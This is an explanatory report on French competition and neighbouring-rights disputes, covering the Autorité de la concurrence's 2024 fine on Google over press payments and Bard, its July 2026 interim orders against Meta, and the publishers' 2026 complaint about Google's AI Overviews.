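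Google may also be able to seek changes earlier. Its draft allowed it to request a revision or an early end at any time, for reasons including new legislation, court rulings and changes in its own products.

If the commitments lapsed, publishers would keep their rights under the 2019 law, including the right to information, but would lose the deadlines, the trustee and the promise of arbitration at Google's expense. The newspaper in the example might not get its arbitrators' decision until August 2027, which could be after the commitments expired, and the draft had no rule for an arbitration still under way at that point.

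## The 2024 fine over Google's chatbot Bard

On 20 July 2023, a year after Google's commitments took effect and a week after it launched its chatbot Bard in France, the Autorité opened a case on its own initiative to check whether Google was keeping those commitments. Its investigators sent Google their report on 13 October, Google settled on 22 December, and the Autorité fined the company €250 million on 15 March 2024. *Décision n° 24-D-03 du 15 mars 2024* (2024) is mostly about how Google calculated its payments to publishers. Only a few of its 65 pages deal with Bard, which Google renamed Gemini in February 2024, but those pages are the nearest thing to a precedent for the complaint about AI Overviews.

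### What a settlement proves

In a French competition settlement (*transaction*), a company agrees not to contest the breaches that the investigators allege. The head of the investigation then proposes a range for the fine, and the Autorité's board sets the amount within it. Google settled without admitting guilt, but the breaches still count as established against it, so the alliance can cite them as fact.

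Because Google did not contest the breaches, the Autorité wrote that it would simply set them out. Google never argued before the board that a duty to be transparent about payment for displayed articles does not extend to a chatbot, and no court reviewed the point. Google could still make that argument about AI Overviews.

The investigators had also alleged a breach of Commitment 3, which requires Google to keep displaying a publisher's content in the same way during talks. The board's final ruling lists breaches only of Commitments 1, 2, 4 and 6 and of the duty to cooperate with the monitoring trustee, and doesn't explain why it omits Commitment 3. Publishers who think an AI answer above the links changes how their content is displayed therefore have no 2024 finding on that commitment to rely on.

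The decision also restates that the Autorité interprets commitments strictly but judges compliance in light of their purpose, and that partial compliance is no defence. Google can rely on a strict reading of the words "display of protected content", while the publishers can rely on the commitments' purpose, which was to correct an imbalance of power and information.

### How Google calculated its offers

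Google built up a common sum and divided it among publishers in five steps, whose percentages are confidential:

1. **Search.** Google took a sample of 1% of French search traffic from July 2020 to June 2021. It credited press results with an equal share of the advertising revenue on each page, scaled the total up and applied a percentage to it.
2. **Discover.** The personalised feed carried no advertising in France at first, so Google extrapolated from countries where it did. It did not name them.
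3. **Google News.** This service earned no advertising revenue anywhere. Google used a fraction of the Discover base and applied a higher percentage, since news matters more to this service.
4. **Other indirect revenue.** Google added a fixed percentage of the three amounts above.
5. **Division.** Each publisher received a share in line with the traffic it got from search engines, as estimated by the analytics company SimilarWeb. Certified political and general news titles received a bonus. Anyone due less than €100 received nothing.

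The table uses invented figures to show the effect of the fourth step. The last column raises the amount for indirect revenue to at least the amount for Search, as Google promised in the settlement, and leaves everything else unchanged.

| Component | 2023 method | After Google's promise |
|---|---|---|
| Search | €5 million | €5 million |
| Discover | €2 million | €2 million |
| Google News | €1 million | €1 million |
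| Other indirect revenue | €0.8 million (10% of the above) | €5 million |
| Total for all publishers | €8.8 million | €13 million |
| A newspaper with a 2% share | €176,000 | €260,000 |

Google defended its percentage for Search by comparing it with other copyright rates, which it put at between 1% and 10%. Book authors typically receive 5–12%, private radio stations pay 4–7% for recorded music, and nightclubs pay 1.65% before discounts. But Google applied its rate only to the revenue it had already attributed to press results, so the amount of that revenue mattered at least as much as the rate.

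### What the Autorité objected to

The largest objection concerned indirect revenue, for which Google offered all publishers a lump sum of less than 1% of its French search advertising revenue in 2022. Google maintained in its method notes that it had no evidence that press content caused any indirect revenue, and that it offered the sum only because the 2021 decision required it. The percentage came from negotiations before the commitments, and publishers who arrived later could not negotiate it.

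The Autorité relied on the Paris court of appeal's 2020 ruling, which listed Google's direct advertising income and then "above all" (*surtout*) the attraction that press content adds to the search engine. It took "above all" to mean that indirect revenue was the largest part of what Google earns from displaying press content. It also used Google's own data to show how small the lump sum was. Google earned over 50% more on average from visits in which people also opened Google News or Discover than from visits in which they did not. This fits the idea that news leads to more searches, but people who open Google News may already be heavier users of Google. The figures made Google's token sum hard to defend, but they don't establish what the right sum would be, and the settlement meant that nobody had to calculate it.

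Google also paid nothing for results that showed only a headline, which made up 20–30% of all press results displayed in Google News in September 2022. The Autorité had said in 2020 that headlines might need case-by-case assessment, and it now suggested a test, such as a minimum number of characters.

Several objections concerned fairness between publishers. Google gave the first result on a page the same credit as the last, although users click on the first far more often. Google replied that weighting results by position would sharply reduce the total, because press results often appear low on the page. The Autorité accepted that a method more generous to all publishers was not wrong in itself. It objected more firmly to the SimilarWeb data, which measured a site's audience rather than how much Google used its articles, and to the €100 threshold, which had no basis in the law or the commitments.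 It also criticised Google for leaving out services such as Maps and Finance, and revenue from readers who moved from press content to YouTube.

Publishers could not check any of this themselves. Google had promised the trustee to send its method note with each offer, but the news site Atlantico waited more than three months for the note. The publisher of *Le Nouveau Détective* received it more than four months after signing its contract, and the technology publisher Humanoid never received it. Even with the note, neither the publishers nor the trustee could reproduce an offer, because Google withheld the total audience figure by which it divided each publisher's traffic. The Figaro group called the basis for indirect revenue incomprehensible.

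All these faults broke Commitment 1, on fair negotiation. The contracts also broke it, because most had no clause for updating payments yearly and the rest updated only the Search component. When the first update fell due in February 2023, Google asked for an extra month because of American stock market rules. The Autorité allowed 48 hours from the publication of Google's annual accounts, and noted that only one publisher was formally entitled to the update.

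### Missing data and a poorly informed trustee

The data reports required by Commitment 2 were also incomplete. Google sent none for magazines hosted on part of a larger site, such as *Voiles et Voiliers* on the Ouest-France site. It left out headline-only results, and for further searches in the same visit it reported only the fraction of revenue that it attributed to press content. When making its offers, Google did not use most of the figures it had supplied. When the small publisher Scrineo asked for the traffic data behind its offer, Google provided Scrineo's own figures but not the total, which Scrineo needed to check its share.

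Google breached Commitment 4 because it had breached Commitment 1. It made its offers within three months, which satisfied the trustee, Accuracy. But the Autorité held that the offers also had to meet the standards of Commitment 1, and Google's terms were too opaque to do so. The Autorité was stricter than Accuracy on several other points as well. No publisher had yet asked an arbitrator to set a payment.

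Accuracy, the trustee, also had difficulties with Google. In November 2022 Google launched an automated system for handling requests, offers and contracts, and Accuracy learned of it by chance on a monthly call three weeks later. Accuracy's invoices were due on receipt, but Google paid them 43 days late on average. Google refused to give some publishers the experts' report on what counts as protected content, although the report was most useful to publishers whose claims it had rejected. It gave Accuracy no adequate means of checking two of the commitments until April 2023, and for Commitment 6 the delay lasted until that autumn. It also pressed Accuracy to share any doubts with it before reporting them to the Autorité, which would have given Google time to adjust its conduct.

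### How Bard used press content

Google told the investigators that Bard worked in five stages. Google collected data, trained a language model called PaLM 2 on it, and adjusted the model for conversation. When a user asked a question, Bard used Google Search to ground its answer. Before Bard displayed the answer, a filter that Google calls a "recitation checker" removed drafts containing recognisable text from press sites.

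Press content was used at several of these stages. Google acknowledged that some of the training data came from the sites of publishers and news agencies, but did not answer when the investigators asked whether those sites were French. To examine grounding and display, the investigators questioned Bard themselves. It summarised the day's news and named French and foreign publishers among its sources. When they asked for an extract from an article, it produced a date, a headline and a text, and attributed them all to a publisher. The alliance supplied similar screenshots.

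These tests are good evidence that Bard drew on current news, since a model trained months earlier could not have contained it. They are weaker evidence of copying, because chatbots can invent headlines and sources, and the Autorité wrote only that Bard *attributed* the headline to the publisher. If Google's filter worked as described, most answers contained no recognisable press text.

Google had not told publishers whether it trained Bard on their articles. The alliance was convinced that Google had used its members' articles, but could only infer this from Bard's answers. DVP, a body that manages the neighbouring right for many publishers, thought such use was likely but could not confirm it. Google was also gathering training data while negotiating the 2022 commitments with the Autorité, and did not mention it.

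The Autorité held that this silence broke the duty of transparency in Commitment 1, because publishers could not know precisely how and when Google used their content. It expressly left open whether the neighbouring right applied. The Autorité's *Related rights*, in its English version, states that the question whether AI use of press publications qualifies for protection "has not yet been settled". The decision adds that the transparency finding does not prejudge whether Bard used "protected content" as the commitments define it. The Autorité's annual report for 2024 took a broader position, citing the case in *Competition & AI* in support of "fair remuneration" for AI uses, but the decision did not require Google to pay for any such use.

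### Refusing Bard meant leaving Search

Until 28 September 2023, Google offered publishers no way to exclude their articles only from Bard. A publisher could block Google's crawler with robots.txt, a file that tells automated programs which parts of a site they may visit, or mark individual pages so that Google would not index them. Either step would also have removed the articles from Search, Discover and Google News.

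A publisher that did this would have lost readers and weakened its claim to payment, since Google paid for content it displayed on those same services. The Autorité found that Google had in this way tied the payment talks to the use of articles in a different product. That broke Commitment 6, which keeps the talks separate from Google's other dealings with publishers.

Google-Extended, launched on 28 September, let publishers refuse the use of their pages for Bard by adding that name to their site's robots.txt file. According to Google, it covered both training and grounding and had no effect on whether the site appeared in Search. It did not apply retroactively. Google said it could not remove a site's contribution from PaLM 2, because the model held no copy of its training data.

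The investigators tested the new control, Google-Extended, on 10 October 2023. The broadcaster TF1 had added it to two of its sites, yet Bard still gave a detailed answer about the day's main news on TF1 and attributed the information to those sites. The Autorité judged that the control was not yet working satisfactorily. However, a chatbot's account of its own sources is not reliable proof, and the same news was probably available elsewhere. Google-Extended does not keep articles out of AI Overviews. Publishers need the exclusion setting introduced in 2026 to do that.

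### The fine and Google's promises

The Autorité based the fine on the seriousness of the breaches and their effect on the competition that the commitments were meant to protect. It treated breaking a commitment as serious in itself, and more so because Google had proposed the terms. Google had broken four of its seven commitments from the day they took effect, and was still breaking them when the investigators reported. The Autorité wrote that Google should have been especially careful with Bard, given how heavily such a service can draw on press content.

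The legal maximum was €26.86 billion, or 10% of Alphabet's worldwide turnover in 2022. The actual fine was less than 1% of that maximum and half the 2021 fine. The public version of the decision does not give the range agreed in the settlement or the share of the fine that was for Bard, so it gives little indication of how large a fine for a breach involving AI alone might be.

Google also proposed corrective measures. Besides increasing the amount for indirect revenue, it promised to:

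- abolish the €100 threshold and divide the money according to its own display figures instead of SimilarWeb's;
- calculate payments for Discover from actual French advertising revenue, which the service had begun to earn;
- report all the revenue from up to six further searches, and explain how it had reached each offer;
- tell publishers how to refuse the use of their content in Bard, and that refusing would not affect their payment talks;
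- appoint a French-speaking contact in Paris for the trustee and pay its invoices on time.

Google promised less on headlines than the Autorité wanted. It would include headline-only results in its data reports but still exclude them from the payment calculation, arguing that not all headlines are protected. The Autorité warned that Google could face further penalties if the measures proved insufficient.

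Google was less conciliatory in public. Sulina Connal, its managing director for news and publishing partnerships, wrote that the fine was "not proportionate to issues raised", TechCrunch reported. Google complained that the Autorité had undervalued its efforts in an environment where "we can't predict which way the wind will blow next", according to Courthouse News. It said it had settled because it was "time to move on". It had agreements with 280 French publishers worth "several tens of millions of euros per year", according to Google's French blog, as cited by OODA Loop. The fine was equal to several years of these payments. Pierre Louette, then vice-president of the alliance, told reporters that the fine showed the Autorité "has not given up on the case", according to the photographers' union UPP.

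### Which findings reach AI Overviews

The duty to inform publishers is the easiest to apply to AI Overviews. They use grounding much as Bard did, and the Autorité applied the duty to Bard even though Google launched it in France a year after the commitments took effect. The Autorité also said it would watch for a repeat in Gemini and Google's other AI services. Google has a better answer this time, since AI Overviews were well known before they reached France and Google publishes guides to how they work. But a newspaper cannot learn from a general guide which of its articles Google used, or how often. If publishers are entitled to know "precisely" how Google uses their content, as the Autorité put it in 2024, the guides may not be enough.

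The finding on Commitment 6 is harder to apply to the 2026 complaint. It depended on Bard being a separate service, because Google was using its control of Search to obtain articles for that other service. AI Overviews are part of Search, and publishers can now refuse them without leaving Search. The alliance would have to show that publishers who refuse still fare worse in ordinary search results, or that AI Mode is in substance a separate product.

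Treating AI Overviews as part of Search has a drawback for Google, however, because it brings them closer to the payment talks. Google's August 2023 contract with Scrineo divides the advertising revenue from a page equally among the ordinary results, including "any other unpaid result on the page". In the earlier example, the press has three of a page's ten results, so it is credited with €0.30 of each €1 the page earns. If an AI Overview counts as an eleventh result with no press content, that falls to €0.27. If Google instead counts two press links inside the Overview as two more results, it rises to €0.42. The launch could therefore reduce or increase what publishers receive, depending on how Google's method note counts results.

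Under the case-by-case approach, publishers can also ask for payment for an article's headline when a link in an AI Overview shows it, even if the AI-written text beside it turns out to be free to use.

The decision is much less helpful to the alliance's complaint that Google used articles without prior authorisation. The Autorité penalised Google for not informing publishers and not offering them a workable way to refuse, but it did not find that Google needed their consent. It also did not examine whether Bard's answers kept readers away from news sites, so the alliance will need other evidence for the loss of traffic.

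## The July 2026 orders against Meta

On 8 July 2026, two weeks before AI Overviews reached France, the Autorité ordered Meta to resume payment talks with the alliance and with DVP, which manages the neighbouring right for many publishers and news agencies. It issued a separate, nearly identical decision for each complainant. The alliance wants a similar order against Google, but its situation with Meta was different because their deal had expired and Meta had made no binding commitments on payment for news.

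### The 2021 deal and its expiry

The alliance and Meta signed a framework agreement on 24 December 2021, according to the Autorité de la concurrence. It contained two licences. Under the first, Meta paid publishers to use their content on its existing services, including Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Under the second, which accounted for most of the money, Meta paid them to supply articles to Facebook News, a separate tab that it opened in France in 2022.

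Meta set each title's payment by ranking it against other French titles on measures such as Facebook followers and mobile audience. The alliance knew that the sums had no direct link to Meta's revenue. According to slides for its board in October 2021, it had accepted incomplete figures on Facebook's French revenue, flat payments, and only a partial explanation of the criteria in return for a large total.

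Most of the money was tied to Facebook News, which Meta closed in France in December 2023. The licence for that product expired a year later. The smaller licence, for existing services, ran out on 31 January 2025. Meta offered to extend it by three months, but the alliance refused, partly because the offer left out the Facebook News money. From 1 February 2025 until the Autorité's decision, Meta paid the alliance's members nothing for the neighbouring right.

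### Meta's offers and the missing data

Talks on a new deal had begun in September 2024. Meta based its first two offers on a two-week experiment it had run on Facebook in the second half of that year. For a sample of French users, it replaced links that showed a picture and text with plain blue links. It then compared how often these users and a control group visited Facebook, and treated the difference as a loss of advertising revenue.

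The real figures are confidential, so the table uses invented ones to show how Meta got from the experiment to an offer.

| Step | Invented figures |
|---|---|
| Facebook's revenue in France in 2024 | $1 billion |
| Revenue lost if visits fall by 1% without previews | $10 million |
| Part due to links posted by users, at 40% | $4 million |
| Alliance members' part of that, at 50% | $2 million |
| Offer after a "good-faith adjustment" that doubles it | $4 million |

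Using a control group was sensible, but the experiment measured only the value of previews, since users in the test could still see and click links to the news. It also lasted two weeks, which is a short time to detect a change in habits. The alliance could check Meta's arithmetic but not the experiment, because Meta did not share the data or explain how it had chosen the sample. Meta also did not justify the size of the adjustment, which shrank from year to year in the first offer.

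In its third and fourth offers, Meta dropped this method and started from the 2021 price for existing services. Its last offer was that same yearly amount for 2025 and 2026, with nothing to replace the Facebook News money.

The alliance also wanted to work out its own price and needed Meta's figures to do so. After a meeting in February 2025, Meta sent the alliance a presentation with the figures it had given orally blacked out. The alliance waited more than nine months for the 2024 French revenues of Facebook, Instagram and Threads, and on 11 September 2025 it received only ranges. By the Autorité's hearing in April 2026, Meta had still not disclosed how often it showed members' articles or how often users clicked on them.

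DVP, which was negotiating for 309 publishers and 60 news agencies, had similar trouble, according to the Autorité de la concurrence's *Décision n° 26-MC-02 du 8 juillet 2026* (2026). Its first talks with Meta lasted from January 2022 to June 2024 and went through nine offers. They ended in a lump sum for October 2019 to December 2024, with no agreed method for calculating it. For the next period, DVP started a counter-offer using a survey of 2,500 social network users, but could not finish it without more figures from Meta. DVP complained to the Autorité on 16 July 2025, and the alliance followed on 16 September.

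### Meta's defence

Meta called it an ordinary commercial dispute and said that making several offers and raising them proved its good faith. It told DVP that news earned it no direct revenue, because advertisers choose which users to reach, not which content to appear beside, and that it could not estimate any indirect revenue. It also accused DVP of obstruction. The Autorité replied that DVP was entitled to ask for the information it needed to judge an offer, and that a company can keep making offers without negotiating in good faith.

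Meta also argued that it had to pay only for links with previews that ordinary users posted on Facebook. It said publishers who posted their own articles accepted terms of service that gave it a free worldwide licence. It also said news links on its other services appeared as plain hyperlinks, which the law exempts.

This argument recalls the free licences that Google obtained in 2019, and the Autorité was just as sceptical of it. The Autorité cited a September 2025 ruling in which the Paris court of appeal rejected a comparable position taken by X, formerly Twitter. It pointed out that Meta's approach left out publishers' photographs and videos, which the 2019 law expressly covers.

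### The test for interim measures, step by step

The Autorité first had to find a likely abuse of a dominant position. Meta argued that the relevant market was the online distribution of news, where it is a minor player. The Autorité chose personal social networks instead, because that is where Meta displays the articles. Facebook and Instagram had 65–75% of that market's audience in the European Economic Area between 2022 and 2024, even when the market included TikTok and Snapchat. EU courts normally treat a share above 50% as proof of dominance.

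The Autorité then identified two likely abuses, both of which had also arisen in the Google case. The first was imposing unfair terms. Meta had decided the method alone, explained it poorly and excluded most uses of news from the talks, and its first offer was 70–80% below the total paid under the 2021 deal. The second was circumventing the 2019 law, mainly by withholding information from publishers. On the second point, the Autorité relied on a May 2026 judgment in another case involving Meta, in which the EU's Court of Justice observed that only the platforms hold the data needed to value press content.

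The Autorité left open until its final decision whether the end of Facebook News justified a lower price. It suggested that assigning most of the 2021 payment to that product may itself have been part of the abuse. Google's commitments guard against this practice, but the alliance had no such protection against Meta.

The harm also had to be serious. Meta replied that it sent publishers little traffic and could not be blamed for the crisis of the press. It said Google's share of traffic to press sites had risen from 56% to 70% between January 2023 and June 2025. The Autorité considered the lack of traffic an aggravating factor. A publisher can sell advertising to readers who reach its site but earns nothing from those who read the news on Facebook and stay there, so it depends more on payment from the platform. Similarly, when Italy's communications regulator calculates fair payment, it deducts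 what publishers earn from the visits a platform sends them.

The Autorité cited a fall in press advertising revenue of about 5% a year between 2019 and 2024 as evidence of the sector's weakness. It also held that depriving publishers of the chance to obtain a proper price for their content is serious harm in principle. That standard is far easier to meet than the 90% loss of revenue that the directory service Amadeus had shown.

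Urgency requires harm that a final decision would come too late to prevent or repair. The Autorité relied on recent events: payments had stopped in early 2025, Meta had introduced a new method, and it was still earning money from the articles. Against DVP, Meta argued that the length of the talks showed there was no urgency. The Autorité answered that it showed how persistent the imbalance was.

This is the weakest of the four steps. Any new agreement must cover the unpaid months, so publishers should eventually recover the money. The case for urgency therefore depends on whether they can afford to wait for it. The Autorité pointed to redundancy plans at the magazine *Le Point* and the publisher Prisma Media, and to two DVP members in insolvency proceedings, but it did not estimate how much Meta's money would have helped them.

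Finally, the Autorité considered the link between Meta's conduct and the harm. Meta blamed the sector's problems on readers' loss of interest and their move to other sources. The Autorité held that it was enough that the conduct contributed to the damage and could seriously endanger the complainant's business, even if other factors had already weakened that business. It said that withholding payment from publishers in difficulty "necessarily" made their position worse, but did not estimate by how much.

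### The four orders

Until the Autorité issues its final decision, Meta must:

1. negotiate in good faith over payment for the use of alliance members' protected content on all its services, using transparent, objective and non-discriminatory criteria, and covering the period since 1 February 2025;
2. give the alliance a set list of data within 15 days of formal notice of the decision, provided the alliance agrees to keep the data confidential, and answer further relevant requests within 15 days;
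3. avoid worsening the way it displays members' content during the talks, compared with the date of the decision;
4. report to the Autorité within four weeks, and then on the fifth working day of each month.

The orders in DVP's favour are the same, except that the talks must cover the period since 1 January 2025.

The data Meta must supply include its 2024 and 2025 revenue from each of its social networks that shows news in France, and two years of monthly figures on how often users saw and clicked on members' articles. Meta must supply the same usage figures for all content on its services, so that publishers can work out their share of the activity. It must also describe the data it collects when it shows an article and list every change in its display rules since 2019.

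The alliance asked the Autorité to keep the old yearly payment in force during the talks, and DVP asked for a provisional payment for 2025 and 2026. The Autorité refused both because any figure it set, even temporarily, would tend to become the final price. It also refused to set a three-month limit for reaching an agreement because it has no power to force the two sides to agree, though in 2020 it had given Google three months to conduct talks.

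If Meta disobeys, the legal ceiling on the fine would be about $20 billion, based on its 2025 turnover.

### Whether the orders cover AI

The dispute was about posts and links on Meta's social networks. Reuters said the orders concerned fees for the use of news by AI tools, while other reports said they concerned posts on Facebook and Instagram. Meta AI, the company's chatbot, appears in the decision only in the description of Meta's business, alongside the deals under which *Le Monde* and *Le Figaro* supply it with news. The Autorité did not consider whether Meta AI used alliance members' articles or whether Meta owed anything for doing so.

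However, the wording of the orders is broader than the dispute. The duty to negotiate applies to "all Meta's services" that reuse protected content, and the ban on worse display applies to all its online services. The alliance could therefore ask to discuss Meta AI. Meta could reply that a chatbot's answers do not contain protected content, and the decision does not settle whether they do.

A second discrepancy concerns the 15-day deadline. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, wrote that Meta had to present a payment framework by then, but the decision sets that deadline for handing over data and sets none for a new offer.

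### The appeal

Both complainants welcomed the orders, according to MLex's *French orders for Meta to negotiate neighboring rights welcomed by publishers* (2026). Meta appealed against both decisions on 6 August, five days before the alliance filed its complaint against Google, and the Paris court of appeal scheduled a hearing for 17 September. On 29 October the court dismissed Meta's appeal in the alliance's case and upheld the orders in full (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). The court registered that case as number 26/12580. The ruling covers only decision 26-MC-01, so it does not decide the appeal against the orders for DVP.

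It is unclear whether Meta has supplied the data. Its monthly reports go to the Autorité, and neither decision requires anyone to publish them.

The Autorité may end its orders early if the law changes. The bill before parliament would let publishers turn to Arcom, the French media regulator, if a platform withheld information or talks failed. Arcom could then set the payment itself, either by choosing one side's proposal or by deciding its own figure, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

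### How Google's position differs

| | Meta in July 2026 | Google in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment deal with the alliance | Expired in January 2025 | In place |
| Commitments on payment for news | None | Binding until July 2027 |
| Data for publishers | Late and incomplete | Standard report due within 10 working days |
| Help if talks fail | None | Trustee and arbitrators |
| Recent event | Payments stopped | AI answers launched |

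Parts of the test would be easier to meet against Google. The Autorité has already found it likely to be dominant in search, and publishers depend on it far more than on Meta. The Meta decision may also help, because in it the Autorité contrasted social networks, which keep users on their own pages, with search engines, which send them elsewhere. The alliance can argue that AI answers make Google more like Facebook, but it would need evidence that readers stop clicking through to publishers' sites.

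Urgency would be harder to establish against Google, because it still has agreements with publishers, whereas the Autorité's main new fact against Meta was that payments had stopped. The alliance would have to rely on the July launch and show that its members were losing readers, or the chance to negotiate over AI answers, in a way that a later decision could not reverse.

Interim measures may be unnecessary against Google, because the Autorité can fine a breach of commitments without going through the four steps. Orders like those against Meta would add less against Google than they did against Meta, since Google's commitments already include most of the same obligations. Such orders would also leave open whether an AI answer uses protected content, because the duty to negotiate has the same limit.

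The third order could add the most. It allows Meta to improve its services only if the changes do no direct or indirect harm to the publishers in the talks, which is a stricter limit than Google's Commitment 5. But the order protects the display as it was on the day of the decision. Against Google, the same wording would preserve a results page that already had AI Overviews at the top. The alliance would need the Autorité to use its power to order a return to the earlier situation, which it did not do with Meta.

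Time is also a problem. The Autorité took almost ten months to act on the alliance's complaint against Meta, twice as long as it took in the first Google case. At that pace, a request made on 11 August 2026 would lead to an order in early June 2027, less than two months before the first term of Google's commitments ends.

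## The launch of AI Overviews in France and the alliance's complaint (July–August 2026)

On 26 March 2025, Google extended AI Overviews to nine European countries: Austria, Belgium, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Poland, Portugal, Spain and Switzerland. It launched them in France almost sixteen months later, on 22 July 2026. The alliance filed its complaint twenty days after the French launch, according to PPC Land (2026), a news site for the marketing industry.

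### Why France had to wait

For more than a year, Google gave no public reason for excluding France from AI Overviews. In May 2026, a user asked on its support forum why the feature had disappeared during a trip to France, according to PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026). The forum's product experts replied that regional restrictions applied.

In June, Sébastien Missoffe, the head of Google France, told the newspaper *Ouest-France* that Google was in talks with the Autorité and had submitted commitments to it, as Soumillon reported in *Google va lancer ses AI Overviews en France cet ete* (2026). In late July he told AFP that there had been regulatory obstacles "qu'on pense avoir levés" (which we think we have removed), according to La Télé's *Les quotidiens français attaquent Google sur les résumés IA en France* (2026). He did not say which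 rule had been the obstacle.

Soumillon added that Google had to offer commitments to get the regulator's approval. This is doubtful, because the 2022 commitments contain no procedure for approving new products. The Autorité would also normally have invited comments on any new commitments, as it did with the December 2021 draft, but it does not appear to have done so. Missoffe may have meant the existing commitments.

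On launch day, the publishers' groups CPA, GESTE and SPIIL wrote in GESTE's *Déploiement d'AI Overviews et AI Mode en France* (2026) that the commitments had "very probably" (*très vraisemblablement*) delayed the features by several months. This is a reasonable inference, because EU law alone cannot explain why Google treated France differently. Eight of the nine countries that got AI Overviews in March 2025 are in the EU and subject to the same copyright directive. France was the only country where Google had made these commitments and had recently been fined €250 million for breaking them.

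The Autorité had also shown an interest in the product. Its president, Benoît Cœuré, told journalists that it was looking at AI Overviews, according to MLex's *Google under scrutiny by French antitrust watchdog over AI Overviews*. On 8 July 2026, at the press conference on the Meta orders, he went further. "Protected content used by AI Overviews must be subject to remuneration under neighbouring rights," he said, in the English version of the alliance's statement published as CEPIC's *Google's AI services* (2026). (CEPIC is a European association of picture agencies.)

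The alliance emphasizes this remark. It shows that, two weeks before the launch, the head of the regulator expected Google to pay for at least some uses. But a president's answer at a press conference does not bind the Autorité's board, and Cœuré spoke only of protected content. He did not say whether a sentence that Google's AI has written from an article counts as protected.

### What publishers knew before 22 July

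Google warned publishers that the features were coming. On 29 June *Ouest-France* revealed that they would launch that summer, as Imperatrice noted in *Adieu les sites web* (2026). Clubic's *Google va faire entrer son moteur de recherche dans l'ère d'AI Overviews* (2026) gave 23 September as the latest launch date.

The newspaper's source was a letter from Google to press publishers, according to Senthor's *Google AI Overviews arrives in France in summer 2026* (2026). In the letter, Google promised publishers control over whether their content appeared in the AI features, figures on how often it appeared, and payment under the neighbouring right. Senthor sells publishers a tool for managing AI crawlers, so it has an interest in making Google's promises look weak, but AFP also reported the promise of payment. According to AFP, as summarised in Drecksler's *Google brings AI Overviews and AI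 Mode to France* (2026), Google wrote to publishers in early July that the AI summaries would count towards their neighbouring-right payments. The dates in the two accounts differ by a few days, so there may have been two letters.

The promises of control and information address the faults that the Autorité found with Bard in 2024, so Google seems to have prepared the French launch with that decision in mind.

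Google did not give publishers a launch date, however. The CPA, GESTE and the SPIIL acknowledged that Google had talked to publishers' representatives in the preceding days, but complained that their members discovered the features at the same time as the public. Google had published its instructions for the exclusion setting on 20 July, and the setting takes one or two days to work, according to PPC Land. A publisher that first learned of the setting from those instructions had almost no time to exclude its articles before the launch.

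GESTE and the two other groups wrote that Google had not properly answered their questions about its terms for using their content, the effects of opting out and the safeguards for publishers. They still had no separate figures for clicks from AI answers. Publishers were also asking for a collective agreement, as Soumillon reported in *Google déploie AI Overviews en France, les médias inquiets* (2026).

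Google informed publishers and offered them terms, but there is no sign that it had agreed those terms with the alliance before it launched the features. Journal du Net's *Google lance AI Overviews en France sans concertation* (2026) described the launch as made without consultation, which goes a little too far if it means that publishers heard nothing.

### The alliance's claims

The alliance argues that Google launched the features before opening transparent, good-faith negotiations. Publishers therefore faced a *fait accompli*, because Google was already using their articles by the time talks could begin. The commitments do not expressly require talks before a launch, so the alliance has to argue that this duty follows from the general promise to negotiate in good faith or from the 2019 law.

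The alliance also objects to Google's offer, which it says was a "simple update" to the existing licence. It wants "dedicated remuneration", which suggests a price for AI uses that publishers can see and negotiate separately. Google could reply that its licences already cover Search, which includes AI Overviews, and that the commitments provide for yearly updates.

That reply works less well for AI Mode. If AI Mode counts as a new service, a single revised sum for everything would not give publishers the distinct price for existing uses that the commitments promise. The alliance, though, calls both features "new uses" of press content. This supports its demand for separate payment but makes it harder to argue that AI Overviews already fall within the ordinary talks about Search.

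The alliance said the only alternative to the update was a technical withdrawal that would reduce publishers' visibility. Google maintains that a site can leave the AI features and keep its place in the ordinary results, Drecksler reported. Both statements can be true, because a newspaper that withdraws keeps its link further down the page but disappears from the answer at the top, where competitors that stay may still appear. This pressure is milder than what publishers faced with Bard, when refusal meant leaving Search altogether. Whether it is still too strong depends on how many readers a publisher loses by withdrawing.

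Finally, the alliance cites an estimate by the media regulator Arcom that AI summaries reduce news sites' traffic by 33–38%. The estimate is for European markets where the features were already running, so it does not measure what has happened in France since 22 July. Landauro obscured this by reporting that traffic on the alliance members' own sites had fallen by that much.

### What the alliance does not contest

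The alliance said it objects to Google's method, not to the innovation. Its president, Marc Feuillée, who also runs the Figaro group, said publishers were not asking to stop it. They are prepared to supply and support AI services if they can negotiate authorisation and be paid in proportion to the value of their content. In its statement, the alliance did not ask the Autorité to make Google switch off AI Overviews, even temporarily.

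Some other groups were less conciliatory. On launch day, Noëlla Boullay of the CPA said of AI Overviews that "we do not want them in France" as long as Google's model stayed the same.

The alliance says it wants the Autorité to make Google respect the 2022 commitments. It added that the complaint still allows for negotiation and aims to restore the conditions for it. The complaint also gives the alliance some leverage in any talks, because Google has already paid two large fines in this dispute and the Autorité must soon decide whether to renew the commitments.

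### Errors in the chronology

CEPIC's English version wrongly dates the €500 million fine to June 2022 and Google's commitments to a month later. The Autorité de la concurrence imposed that fine in July 2021, for breaches of its 2020 orders, and accepted the commitments on 21 June 2022, as it confirmed when it announced the later fine. The translation also describes the Autorité as "sanctioning" Google in April 2020, when it only issued interim measures.

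For the complaint, the relevant precedent for breaking the commitments is the €250 million fine of March 2024, which the translated statement leaves out. Google paid the €500 million fine before those commitments existed.

Google made the commitments to the Autorité, and they also protect publishers that have no licence with Google. So a publisher can rely on them without showing that Google broke its contract. eNCA's *French newspapers target Google over AI summaries*, an AFP report, mistakenly described the commitments as part of a compensation deal with French media groups, as did Duchêne.

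Several reports also said that Google signed agreements with 450 French publishers in 2022. Google counted only 280 in March 2024, so 450 is probably the total by the summer of 2026.

### Google's reply and the revised payment method

According to Duchêne, Google responded on the day of the complaint that it had reassessed its payment system to properly account for "the display of protected content within AI Overviews and AI Mode". It added that publishers could choose whether to appear in the features. A week later, Tyto's *AI Dispute Adds Heat to a Harsh Summer for the French Press* (2026), a briefing by a public relations firm, reported Google's position that it had notified publishers, proposed a new payment model and was still negotiating with the French press.

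The evidence suggests that Google changed its method of paying the press before the alliance complained. Google had told publishers by early July that AI summaries would count towards payment, and the alliance's complaint about an offer to update the licence only makes sense if Google had already made that offer. Google announced the change publicly after the complaint, and the headline of Journal du Net's *Google annonce avoir modifié sa méthode de rémunération de la presse* (2026) gave the impression that the change itself also came afterwards.

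Google has not published a new rate or formula. Its 2023 method divided the advertising revenue from a results page among the ordinary results on it. Google needed to change this method because AI Mode has no list of ordinary results. If users moved from ordinary Search to AI Mode and Google kept the 2023 method, payments to publishers would tend to fall.

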